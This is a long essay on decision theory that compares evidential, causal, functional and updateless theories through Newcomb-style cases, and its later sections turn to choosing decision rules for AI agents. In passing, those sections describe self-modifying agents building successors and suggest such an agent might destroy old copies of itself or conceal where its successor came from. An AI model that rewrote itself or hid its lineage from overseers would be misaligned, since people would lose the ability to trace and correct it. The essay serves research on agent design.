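Rob Bensinger replied that the policy of obeying Don't Make Things Worse itself makes things worse, and that CDT would recommend giving it up. An agent who replaces CDT with whatever CDT recommends loses the feature that made CDT attractive. bmg did not consider this an objection, because the principle is about single decisions, and it is not strange for an agent to rationally commit to breaking it later. Another commenter, ESRogs, doubted that anyone's intuitions are that precise. "A rational person wouldn't do something that definitely makes things worse" sounds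 about as obvious as the original principle, but it is a claim about people, and it may be better to be the kind of person who sometimes makes things worse.

ESRogs has a point, and the principle is also hard to use in support of CDT over EDT. Both theories obey it when the boxes are transparent. They recommend different choices when the box is closed, but there they disagree about what the principle means. A causal decision theorist thinks that taking one box definitely costs her $1,000, while an evidentialist thinks it is excellent news about how much money she will get.

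### Should the correct theory endorse itself?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the other side in *Functional Decision Theory*. They expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, and they reserve "rational" for procedures that our best theory endorses. They know that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and Joyce, accept that rational advice can change over time. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that advises you to stop using it as soon as possible deserves some credit for exposing its flaws, but isn't a strong candidate for the correct theory.

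Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if you had. This is close to step 4. Parfit would deny it, because he thinks the man with the drug is rational to make himself ignore threats but irrational when he ignores them. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a man who could reliably ignore threats without the drug would not need it and would be perfectly rational.

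They also ask us to imagine parents who hide decision theory textbooks from their children, in case the children come to believe the correct theory and suffer for it. This is uncomfortable, but a causal decision theorist who expects her daughter to meet many predictors has a good causal reason to hide the book, just as she might hide a true but unpopular book from a daughter living under a dictator.

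Yudkowsky and Soares agree that not every failure should count against a theory. They exclude problems that reward or punish agents for how they reach a decision, or for what they would do in some other problem. They informally call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor considers only whether you will take one box, not why.

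This exclusion is narrower than the one in the 2025 article, which excludes Newcomb's problem entirely when the forecast depends on the agent's strategy. It is also hard to make precise, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit. If someone punishes everyone who acts as a copy of you would, you always lose and other people may not, even though the punishment depends only on what each person does.

Whether a test is fair also depends on how we count problems, which the idea of fairness doesn't settle. In Weatherson's coin game, the agent's payoff on heads depends on what she would have said on tails. If heads and tails are two problems, the game is unfair and EDT's failure can be excused, but if the whole game is one problem, it is fair and the excuse is lost.

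### The same exclusions for both theories

One example can test both theories. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that she will face Newcomb's problem, with a closed box and a prediction that has not yet been made, and credence 0.5 that she will face the smoking lesion. In the version of the lesion from *Functional Decision Theory*, smoking is worth $1,000 and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99 per cent of the time, and other people 1 per cent of the time. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.5, and I assume that her choice of strategy is no evidence of whether she has it, although smoking would be.

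| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Score in advance | Theory that picks these acts on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Smoke | 745,500 | Neither |
| One box | Abstain | 745,000 | EDT |
| Both boxes | Smoke | 256,000 | CDT |
| Both boxes | Abstain | 255,500 | Neither |

EDT and CDT give the same scores here because the strategy is evidence only about the forecast, which it also influences. So they agree in advance about which strategy is best, but neither follows it. In a related observation, which Yudkowsky and Soares take up, Burgess notes that a causal agent would gladly commit before the forecast to taking one box, but would refuse to commit to not smoking.

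With no exclusions, both theories fail the test. CDT falls short by 489,500 and EDT by 500, but these amounts depend on the payoffs I chose. If the boxes were transparent, EDT would also pick both and fall short by about as much as CDT.

The exception as Pettigrew and colleagues wrote it excludes Newcomb's problem, so CDT passes, while EDT still fails in the lesion case. This result favors CDT, but it is fragile. If planning to smoke raised the agent's credence in the lesion by more than about 0.001, EDT would recommend abstaining in advance as well, and its own strategy would rank highest. EDT also passes if the agent knows her own cravings well enough that she learns nothing new about the lesion from smoking.

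If each theory can be defended only by appeal to the kind of impact it takes into account itself, the cases of the traveller and the man buying boxes count against CDT, while only the lesion case counts against EDT. The stricter version therefore seems to me to favour EDT.

An evidentialist has no reason to accept the first set of exclusions if she thinks CDT is wrong to ignore evidence about the boxes. A causal decision theorist can object to the second set because it excuses EDT whenever a strategy is good news, even if adopting it does no good. To choose between the two sets, we would need to know which kind of impact matters to a rational choice, which is what EDT and CDT disagree about.

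## Rules that choose a policy first

EDT and CDT undermine themselves when the agent's ranking of strategies in advance disagrees with her ranking of acts when she has to choose. The obvious repair is to drop the later ranking, so that she ranks whole strategies once and then takes the act that the best one assigns to the problem she faces.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's rule of doing what you would have bound yourself to do is of this kind. He calls it *cohesive decision theory*, and defines the cohesive expected utility of a strategy f as:

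CoEU(f) = Σ P₀(w : f) × u₀(w)

Each w is a complete way the world might be, and P₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial credences and utilities. P₀(w : f) is her initial credence in w, supposing she acts in line with f. In the evidential version, this is the conditional credence P₀(w | f). In the causal version, it is her credence that w would come about if she acted in line with f. She then performs the act that the highest-scoring strategy specifies.

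When Newcomb's boxes are transparent, the evidential version scores the policy of always taking one box at 990,000, the same score EDT gives it before the agent looks. So she leaves the $1,000 behind whether she sees that the other box holds the million or is empty, and if it is empty she goes home with nothing. The causal version recommends the same policy only if her strategy could influence the forecast.

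The rule doesn't require the agent to have willpower or to have thought about the problem beforehand. But it is bad advice for people with little willpower. Under the rule, Meacham's alcoholic should go to the bar, even though she expects she would drink there.

### Which credences count as initial

Cohesive decision theory passes the test by construction if we score the strategies with P₀. The choices it recommends make up the top-ranked strategy, so no strategy can score higher. The proof doesn't use any of the four conditions required for EDT and CDT.

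Strictly, Meacham defined self-recommendation only for rules that depend on the agent's present credences, present utilities and available acts. He therefore offers a second formula that fits the definition:

CoEU₂(f) = Σ P(i) × [Σ Pᵢ(w : f) × u(w)]

Each Pᵢ is a set of credences she might have started with, P(i) is her present credence that she started with Pᵢ, and u is her present utility function.

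Both formulas leave open what "initial" means. It could mean the first credences the agent ever had, but Meacham finds that arbitrary. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, or those that an ideal subject in her situation would start with. The choice affects which act the formulas recommend. An agent who has always known what is in the transparent boxes should take both if the formulas use her first credences, but only one if they use a prior without evidence.

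She could instead re-rank all the strategies each time, using her current credences. But then her ranking would change as she learned things, and her rule would undermine itself just as EDT does when the boxes are transparent. Only a rule with fixed credences passes by construction, and only when judged by those credences.

### Resolute, updateless and functional

Several theories have a similar structure. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. David Gauthier and Michael Bratman proposed related rules. Meacham points out that these rules, unlike his, depend on whether the agent has actually made a plan or commitment. If Eve has resolved to stop after a hundred pieces of apple, they require her to stop there, whereas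 cohesive decision theory only permits her to stop at some point.

*Updateless decision theory* applies the idea to a computer program. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines a program that receives its memories and observations as input. It chooses its output by considering what would follow, everywhere that anything computes the same function, if it gave one output and not another. It never explicitly updates its probabilities. A later version, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out formally, scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs:

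EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the program's probability that E occurs if it implements the mapping f. The program finds the best mapping once, then uses that mapping to look up its answers.

Such a program can still learn. In Dai's example, it must predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and it scores points for accuracy. The best mapping gives red a probability of 1/2 for the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball, as conditionalization would. Because the mapping already specifies how predictions change with the draws, the program does not need to update the probabilities it uses to rank mappings.

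*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is a close relative. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory*, and Levinstein and Soares presented it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). An agent who follows FDT asks which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome. She considers interventions on the function's output for her present observations, rather than on her physical act as in CDT. Her observations determine which output she is choosing, but she doesn't use them to rule out possibilities. So even when she can see the million, she considers what the predictor would have done if the function's output had been to take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that ranks whole policies (their word for strategies), though the version in their paper ranks single outputs.

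According to FDT, a good forecast depends on the agent's decision function, much as two calculators' answers to the same sum depend on the same arithmetic, but a lesion does not depend on that function. FDT therefore recommends taking one box and smoking. When the agent might face either problem, EDT and CDT both rank this combination first in advance, though neither follows it.

FDT also gives the popular answer in *Parfit's hitchhiker*. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce a promise to pay but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver is equally accurate about honest people, a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average and a policy of not paying costs $990,000. FDT therefore recommends paying, whereas CDT and EDT both recommend not paying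 once she is in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem in another setting, yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a causal version, *policy-based causal decision theory*, in which the agent refuses to condition on observations she makes at certain times. Barnett argues that this refusal is a virtue in an agent who, like the hitchhiker, has to give reliable assurances.

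### Paying after you have lost the toss

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post, Vladimir Nesov described a case that tests how far people will take this idea. Omega, a being who is always honest and predicts people very well, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again.

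Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth:

(0.5 × 10,000) − (0.5 × 100) = 4,950

The policy of refusing is worth 0, so a rule that ranks policies by these credences recommends paying. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, because you already know the coin landed tails and paying can only cost you $100.

The policy-first rule fails here if we score it with your credences after you learn that the coin landed tails. If your credence in heads is h, the policy of paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive only if h is above about 0.01. Once you know the coin landed tails, h is 0 and the policy is worth −100, so your credences rank the policy you are following below the policy of refusing. Savage's theory doesn't have this problem when acts have no bearing on the state.

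*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. You hear about the game only after the toss, so you may never have had a credence of 0.5 that this coin would land heads. The number has to come from what you would have thought if someone had described the game to you earlier, or from a prior that uses no evidence. Resolute choice gives you no reason to pay, because you never made a plan. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating these theories' recommendations as something like cooperation with your past self, which is easier to accept if your past self had a view on the matter.

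A prior also has to cover beings you haven't met. An early commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. Under an updateless rule, you still follow the better policy by this comparison after you have met Omega and know that you won't meet No-mega.

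The case for paying is stronger if the game is symmetrical. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always refuse gain nothing, while people who always pay gain $9,900 for certain, so nobody has to give up money for the sake of a possibility that didn't happen.

### Taking the box with the bomb

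William MacAskill pushes the same reasoning much further in his case *Bomb*, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor simulated you, and put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right. She left a note saying she predicted you would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever respond to your choice.

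FDT recommends Left. If your death is as bad as losing D dollars, the policy of taking Left even when you see a bomb costs D/10²⁴ dollars on average, because you will face the bomb only if the predictor makes a mistake. The policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. So Left is better in advance unless D is above 10²⁶. But once you see the bomb, you know that taking Left costs D dollars and taking Right costs $100.

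MacAskill says this violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, the principle that if you are certain what each act will bring you, you should choose the one with the highest utility. CDT and EDT both satisfy the principle here, and he considers FDT's advice much less plausible than the worst advice either of them gives.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that people who would take Left almost never see the bomb. It quotes a comment that compares the objection to mocking passengers for boarding a plane that crashed, when we should judge their decision by what they knew when they boarded. The comparison leaves out the difficult part of the case, which is that you can see the bomb, while the passengers didn't know that their plane would crash.

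Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, gives a more direct defense of using the earlier probabilities. He thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge policies by how well they do across everything that could have happened. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that other outcomes were possible. This explains why taking Left is the best policy, but it doesn't give someone looking at the bomb a reason to care about the other outcomes unless she already accepts that she should act on the best policy.

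Another commenter notes that the advice depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one, so updateless decision theory recommends Right. The conflict arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb, in which case you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you care only about yourself, you should still take Right, since your choice saves your life if you are real and makes no difference to you if you are simulated. The commenter adds that updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utilities belong to whole histories of the world and don't depend on which person in them is you.

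### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to FDT with a less exotic case. A blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose to avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

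He also questions the claim that FDT's followers do better. Among people who face the same problem, such as blackmail or a Newcomb problem in which the million is visible, those who follow CDT do better. FDT's followers can do better only if we also count how FDT affects which problems people face. Even then, the result depends on the environment, since someone might punish people for using FDT, although its defenders would call that unfair.

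His example *Procreation* is harder to dismiss as unfair. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a happy childless life is worth 10 to him, a miserable life with children 3, and never existing 0. If his credence that his father followed FDT is 0.8, having children scores 3. Not having them scores only 0.2 × 10 = 2, because if FDT recommended against children, his father would probably have had none and he would not exist. So FDT recommends having children, although they would make him miserable.

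Yet the son can't influence his father by adopting a rule. If he ranked his strategies by CDT, he would put staying childless first. FDT ranks having children first because it compares what would happen if the theory's output were different for everyone who ever used it. So whether FDT recommends itself here depends on whether we suppose that one man adopts a strategy or that a function has a different output everywhere.

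Schwarz also doubts that we can make sense of this supposition. Logic determines the output of a mathematical function, so an agent who supposes a different output is supposing something impossible, and in ordinary logic anything follows from an impossibility. If FDT recommends one box, supposing that it recommended two would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. He suggests supposing instead that the agent is the kind of person who makes a certain choice, which is at least possible.

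Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that an agent only needs to answer narrow questions about how predictors would respond. Demski adds that updateless decision theory avoids the difficulty in single-player games, where the rules determine the expected utility of every policy.

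Schwarz would rather change what agents care about than how they choose. If a man is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, CDT tells him to refuse a blackmailer. His pride may protect him, but it doesn't help CDT pass the test, which holds the agent's utilities fixed.

### Wondering whether you are the simulation

The uncertainty in Bomb about who is real suggests a way to keep CDT and change the agent's beliefs. Suppose Newcomb's predictor makes the forecast by simulating the agent, and she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. With credence 0.5 that she is the simulation, and provided that she cares about what the real person gets, CDT favours taking one box by:

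(0.5 × 1,000,000) − (0.5 × 1,000) = 499,500

It favours one box whenever her credence that she is the simulation is above about 0.001.

The question of what her credence should be is a version of the *Sleeping Beauty* problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory in between. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because she has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say it should be 1/3, because in the long run only a third of awakenings follow heads.

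Conitzer (2015) proves in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that a thirder who uses CDT always follows a policy with the highest expected payoff in advance, provided the game is *additive*. In an additive game, each choice adds an amount to the total that doesn't depend on her choices on other awakenings, and no choice affects how often she wakes or what she knows when she does. Suppose Left pays 3 on a heads awakening and Right pays 2 on a tails awakening. A halfer values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1, so she chooses Left. A thirder values Left at 1 and Right at about 1.33, so she chooses Right. Always choosing Right is worth 2 in advance, because it pays twice after tails, while always choosing Left is worth 1.5.

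The proof is much like Savage's. A policy's expected payoff, calculated in advance, is the sum of the payoffs at each awakening, each multiplied by the probability of the coin outcome that leads to that awakening. A thirder's credence in each awakening is proportional to that probability, so she weighs her payoffs the same way when she wakes.

The result doesn't extend to games in which her choices interact. In Conitzer's *Three Awakenings*, Beauty wakes three times, with no coin toss, and receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. She is sure that her choices on the other two awakenings match each other. Pressing Right now therefore gains her $100 whether she presses it on both of the others or on neither, so CDT recommends pressing it. She does so every time and receives $100, when never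 pressing it would have earned her $200. Her beliefs about which day it is can't explain the loss, since the days are all alike.

If she followed EDT, she would press Left in that game, but EDT can go wrong in additive games. Suppose Left pays 5 after heads in the earlier example. In advance, always choosing Left is then worth 2.5, and always choosing Right is still worth 2. An evidential thirder counts the second tails awakening twice, once in her credence and once because her choice is evidence that she makes the same choice at both awakenings. She therefore values Left at about 1.67 and Right at about 2.67, and chooses Right.

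Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far beliefs like a thirder's can lead CDT to the policy that is best in advance in problems with predictors and similar agents. If a predictor is right 75 per cent of the time, the agent can think of the predictor as tossing a coin to decide whether to simulate her or fill the box at random. As a thirder, she then has credence 1/3 that she is the simulation, and CDT favours one-boxing by about 332,667 per choice. She makes 1.5 choices on average, so the total is 499,000, which is exactly the advantage of one-boxing calculated in advance.

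Cooper and colleagues prove that this works whenever the agent can treat the others' behaviour as depending on a fixed number of independent samples of her own choice. If their behaviour depends on her policy in some other continuous way, she can approximate that dependence with a series of such simulations. If the dependence is also differentiable, a method they call "Generalised Generalised Thirding" gives her suitable beliefs without any simulations. Under these beliefs, CDT permits every policy that EDT would judge best in advance.

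The approach stops working if a tiny change in her policy can make others' behaviour jump. Cooper and colleagues show that in some such cases, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes CDT compatible with the best policy. They also assume that choices at different times are independent random draws once everyone's policies are fixed, and show this assumption is necessary.

Even where the method works, CDT may permit worse policies as well as the best one. Bomb is an example if the predictor always shows the simulation a bomb and the simulation cares about the real person. Someone with the policy of taking Right will see a bomb both as the simulation and in reality, so when she sees one, her credence that she is the simulation is about 1/2. Switching to Left would save the real person $100 if she is the simulation and kill her if she is real, so CDT recommends staying with Right.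 Someone with the policy of taking Left hardly ever sees a bomb in reality, so when she sees one, she is almost certain that she is the simulation. If she took Right, the predictor would put a bomb in front of the real person, who would take Left and die, so CDT recommends staying with Left. CDT therefore permits both policies. But before the predictor runs the simulation, CDT ranks only Left as best, so it is still weakly self-undermining.

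## Choosing a decision rule for an AI agent

People can't easily change how they make decisions, but someone who builds an AI agent has to give it a way of making them, either by writing a rule into its code or by training it until it behaves in some regular way. She will want to know which rule is likely to do best and, if the agent can rewrite itself, how it would change. If she trained the agent instead of coding a rule, she also has to find out which rule it follows.

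The cases where EDT and CDT disagree are less far-fetched for software than for people. MacDermott and colleagues point out that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or reliable predictors of their behaviour, whereas other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that agents that interact strategically often already run on models from the same family.

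### Choosing before anyone has looked

A designer usually picks the rule before anyone has inspected the system or predicted what it will do. Her choice can therefore influence the predictions, and she can account for that influence even if she reasons causally.

The mechanised causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues, which have separate nodes for the agent's decision and the rule behind it, show how. Every other variable also has such a second node, its mechanism, which fixes how it responds to its causes. In Newcomb's problem, two routes lead from the rule to the payoff:

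rule → decision → payoff

rule → predictor's mechanism → prediction → payoff

Write do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x from outside and changes only what lies downstream of X. If D is the agent's decision, U its payoff and o whatever it has observed, an agent that follows CDT gives act d the score:

E[U | do(D = d), o]

E stands for the expected value. The designer sets the rule R instead:

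E[U | do(R = r)]

The calculation now includes both routes, and o drops out because the agent hasn't observed anything yet. A one-boxing rule scores 990,000 and a two-boxing rule scores 11,000, the same scores CDT gives before the forecast.

For the version with transparent boxes, Meacham had to exclude agents who would make every forecast false. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the million, so every rule gets a definite score. An agent that takes one box when it sees the million and both when it doesn't scores (0.99 × 1,000,000) + (0.01 × 1,000) = 990,010. An agent that always takes both boxes, as EDT and CDT recommend, scores 11,000.

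A designer could measure these scores by giving different rules to many copies of a system at random and recording their payoffs. An agent that ranks rules in this way, and then acts on the best one whatever it observes, follows what MacDermott and colleagues call updateless CDT. They know of no comparable experiment for FDT. They compare the theories on three problems:

| | Closed box | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
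|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT defects against its twin in the prisoner's dilemma because changing one agent's rule doesn't physically change the other's. But the designer writes the code that both agents run, so the designer's choice changes both rules. Suppose two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Each agent gets 2 if the code cooperates with its copies and 1 if it follows CDT, so a designer who reasons causally should make the agents cooperate.

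A designer should make an agent and its copy cooperate only while she can still change both. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that if she can edit one agent after the copying, CDT correctly tells her to make that agent defect.

They also describe two ways to extort money from an AI agent that trades stocks. In one, a researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code has written a computer virus that would cost both him and the agent at least $150 million. The agent can deactivate the virus by paying $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT and EDT both recommend paying. A designer who writes the agent's code beforehand should make it refuse to pay, because the researcher will then not release the virus.

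The other scheme works only on EDT. The agent has credence 0.004 that a scandal will cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and it wouldn't. The message explains all this. An agent that follows EDT reasons that paying means there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a loss of $150 million, so it pays. Yet paying can't prevent a scandal. The expected losses of the two policies, in millions of dollars, are:

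Pay: (0.996 × 100) + (0.004 × 150) = 100.2

Refuse: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

Before the message arrives, EDT ranks refusing far higher than paying, so it undermines itself here. The problem condition fails because a policy of paying makes the message very likely.

The best rule for an agent depends on which predictors, copies and blackmailers it will meet, so the designer has to estimate this. Her causal argument covers only those that her choice can still influence. If a forecaster has already studied her and predicted what she will build, then, like someone standing in front of the boxes on Wednesday, she can no longer change the prediction.

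### What a causal agent would turn itself into

Installing CDT and letting the agent correct it may not be safe. An agent that sees a better rule has every reason to adopt it. Soares and Fallenstein agree that self-modifying agents would remove much of the bad behaviour, but they doubt that such agents would end up with a good rule.

If the agent in the two-copies example can rewrite itself before it is copied, CDT recommends becoming an agent that cooperates with its copy, since the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If the agent can first rewrite itself only after the copying, CDT recommends staying as it is. One copy's rewriting doesn't influence the other's, so each copy keeps CDT, defects and gets 1. The agent has the same goals at both times, but the things it can influence have changed.

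CDT therefore recommends a successor, known as *Son-of-CDT*, that keeps choosing whatever would have been best by the causal picture at the moment of the rewrite. If the rewrite happens at 7 a.m., the successor takes account of correlations between its choices and the rest of the world that form after 7 a.m. and ignores those that formed earlier.

For example, suppose one predictor scanned the agent's code at 6 a.m. and a second will scan it at 8 a.m. At noon each will present the agent with a closed-box Newcomb problem. Both are right 99 per cent of the time, and the first can work out from the old code how the agent will rewrite itself. At 7 a.m. the first forecast is beyond the agent's influence but the second isn't. Son-of-CDT takes both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second:

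| | Scan at 6 a.m. | Scan at 8 a.m. | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son-of-CDT | 11,000 | 990,000 | 1,001,000 |
| An agent whose original code takes one box from both | 990,000 | 990,000 | 1,980,000 |

Seeing this table would not lead a CDT agent to build a successor that takes one box from everybody. By 7 a.m. the first predictor has already made its forecast. Whatever that forecast was, under CDT a successor that leaves this predictor's second box behind is $1,000 poorer than one that takes both. The table compares agents that started with different code, and the agent can't change which code it started with.

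Son-of-CDT passes the test of self-recommendation if we score it by the causal picture at 7 a.m., much as cohesive decision theory passes if we score it by the agent's initial credences. Son-of-CDT needn't resemble any theory philosophers have proposed. If the agent expected someone to reward programs for choosing alphabetically, it would build a program that chose alphabetically.

### Retro blackmail

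Soares and Fallenstein designed a case to show why the old correlations matter. The researcher with the virus has obtained the agent's original source code. Before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will always refuse to pay. The researcher knows this, and he predicts from the original code whether the agent will do it.

An agent that would make the change is safe, because the researcher foresees the refusal and keeps the virus to himself. But consider how an agent that follows CDT compares its options. Its rewrite has no influence on the researcher's prediction, which he bases on the old code. Let p be its credence that he will release the virus. The expected losses in millions of dollars are then:

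Rewrite and refuse: 150 × p

Don't rewrite, and pay if necessary: 100 × p

So the agent leaves itself as it is. The researcher foresees that too, releases the virus and collects $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if the agent is certain the virus is coming, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the change.

Acting earlier doesn't help the agent. Even before the researcher steals anything, the agent treats what he will infer from its original code as independent of any change it makes now. For this kind of blackmailer, the relevant moment is when the program first existed, and only the designer acted before then. A running agent that applies updateless CDT also pays the blackmailer.

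EDT, by contrast, recommends the rewrite if the agent doesn't yet know whether the researcher has released the virus, because the agent's choice to rewrite itself is then evidence of what he predicted. But as the transparent boxes showed, EDT doesn't recommend acting on a correlation once the agent has seen how things turned out. The two theories therefore seem to lead to different successors, since a causal agent leaves out the correlations it can no longer influence, while an evidential agent leaves out those its observations have already settled.

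This limits a claim Yudkowsky made in 2010 for timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. He wrote that a causal or evidential agent, given the option, would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems. That is right for many problems that begin after the choice, but retro blackmail falls outside the class. Yudkowsky has since said that decision theory has several stable end points, and that CDT develops into Son-of-CDT, not FDT. He compares this to an AI system's goals, which won't necessarily become the ones we want just because the system gets better at improving itself.

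### Building a causal agent anyway

Some people in AI safety think this matters little in practice. A CDT agent with good goals will soon replace itself with something that handles new predictors well, and we can trust the replacement because a well-meaning agent chose it. Retro blackmail requires someone who holds the agent's original code and can predict what it will do, including how it will rewrite itself. The agent might prevent this by destroying old copies or concealing where its successor came from. CDT also has a workable definition, whereas FDT still lacks an account of what else would be different if a function's output were different.

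Yudkowsky's reply uses the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player is an agent known to refuse anything less than $9.99. An agent that follows CDT will offer $9.99 and keep a cent. It would like to build a successor that gets better terms, but it expects the other agent to keep refusing lower offers no matter what it builds. A successor that insisted on an even split would get nothing, so the CDT agent builds one that also offers $9.99.

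The defender can answer that if no such opponent exists yet, a capable agent with good goals could prevent one from ever existing. That may be true of a single system far ahead of all the others. The answer is weaker for the agents that companies now deploy in large numbers, because they meet each other from the start and may share much of their training.

Yudkowsky himself accepts a limited version of the proposal. He thinks a causal agent might be good enough for a first powerful system with one bounded task, provided that it reasons only about things close to that task, lacks general superintelligence and can't freely modify itself. He adds that its builders should still understand the more sophisticated theory, so they know which kinds of reasoning to restrict. This seems to me the more defensible way to use CDT, because it depends on keeping the agent away from the problems where CDT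 fails, not on the agent's successor repairing the damage.

### What learning from rewards selects for

A designer who trains a system doesn't choose its rule directly, and the training may favour a rule she would have rejected. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Their learners estimate the value of each act from the rewards that follow it, in environments that respond to the learner's policy. Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner can settle on a policy only if every act the policy selects is optimal when the environment responds to that policy.

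Newcomb's problem shows what this implies. Suppose the learner takes one box with probability π, and the predictor, who knows π but not how the next choice will turn out, fills the opaque box with probability π. The average rewards are:

After taking one box: π × 1,000,000

After taking both: (π × 1,000,000) + 1,000

Taking both boxes looks better by $1,000 at every value of π, so the learner does it increasingly often. As it does, π falls, and both averages fall with it. The learner ends up earning close to $1,000 per round, though always taking one box would have earned it $1,000,000. Bell and colleagues also found environments in which the learner normally never settles. If the predictor could foresee each individual choice, the average after taking one box would be far higher, and the same learner would take one box.

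An experiment in 2026 produced a similar effect in Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers had it play a prisoner's dilemma against other instances of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each, two defectors got 0, and a lone defector got 2 while its partner lost 1. For each prompt they sampled 16 responses, scored each one by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those above the group's average.

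Suppose 12 of the 16 responses cooperate. Each cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, and each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors:

Cooperator: (11 − 4) / 15 = 0.47

Defector: (12 × 2) / 15 = 1.6

The training therefore pushes the model towards defection until every response defects and scores 0. If they had all cooperated, each would have scored 1. The scoring compares one response with another while holding the rest of the group fixed, which is how CDT compares acts. Comparing the average scores of whole groups would favour cooperation.

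The effect spread beyond the game. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory. On 130 questions about decision problems, 24 of its answers moved from EDT's recommendation to CDT's and 2 moved the other way. Developers are unlikely to train a commercial model on exactly this game, and nobody has a good estimate of how strong the effect would be in ordinary training with several agents. But a designer who wants her agents to cooperate with their copies could accidentally train them not to.

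### What language models say

The 130 questions belong to DTBench, a benchmark that grew out of a dataset Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark now has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions about predictors, copies and similar agents. Of these, 407 test skill and have objectively correct answers. They include questions about what EDT would recommend in a given case. The other 130 ask for the model's own verdict, for instance on whether to take one box.

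Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the skill questions correctly, compared with the 40 per cent expected from random guessing. So the best models know what the theories recommend.

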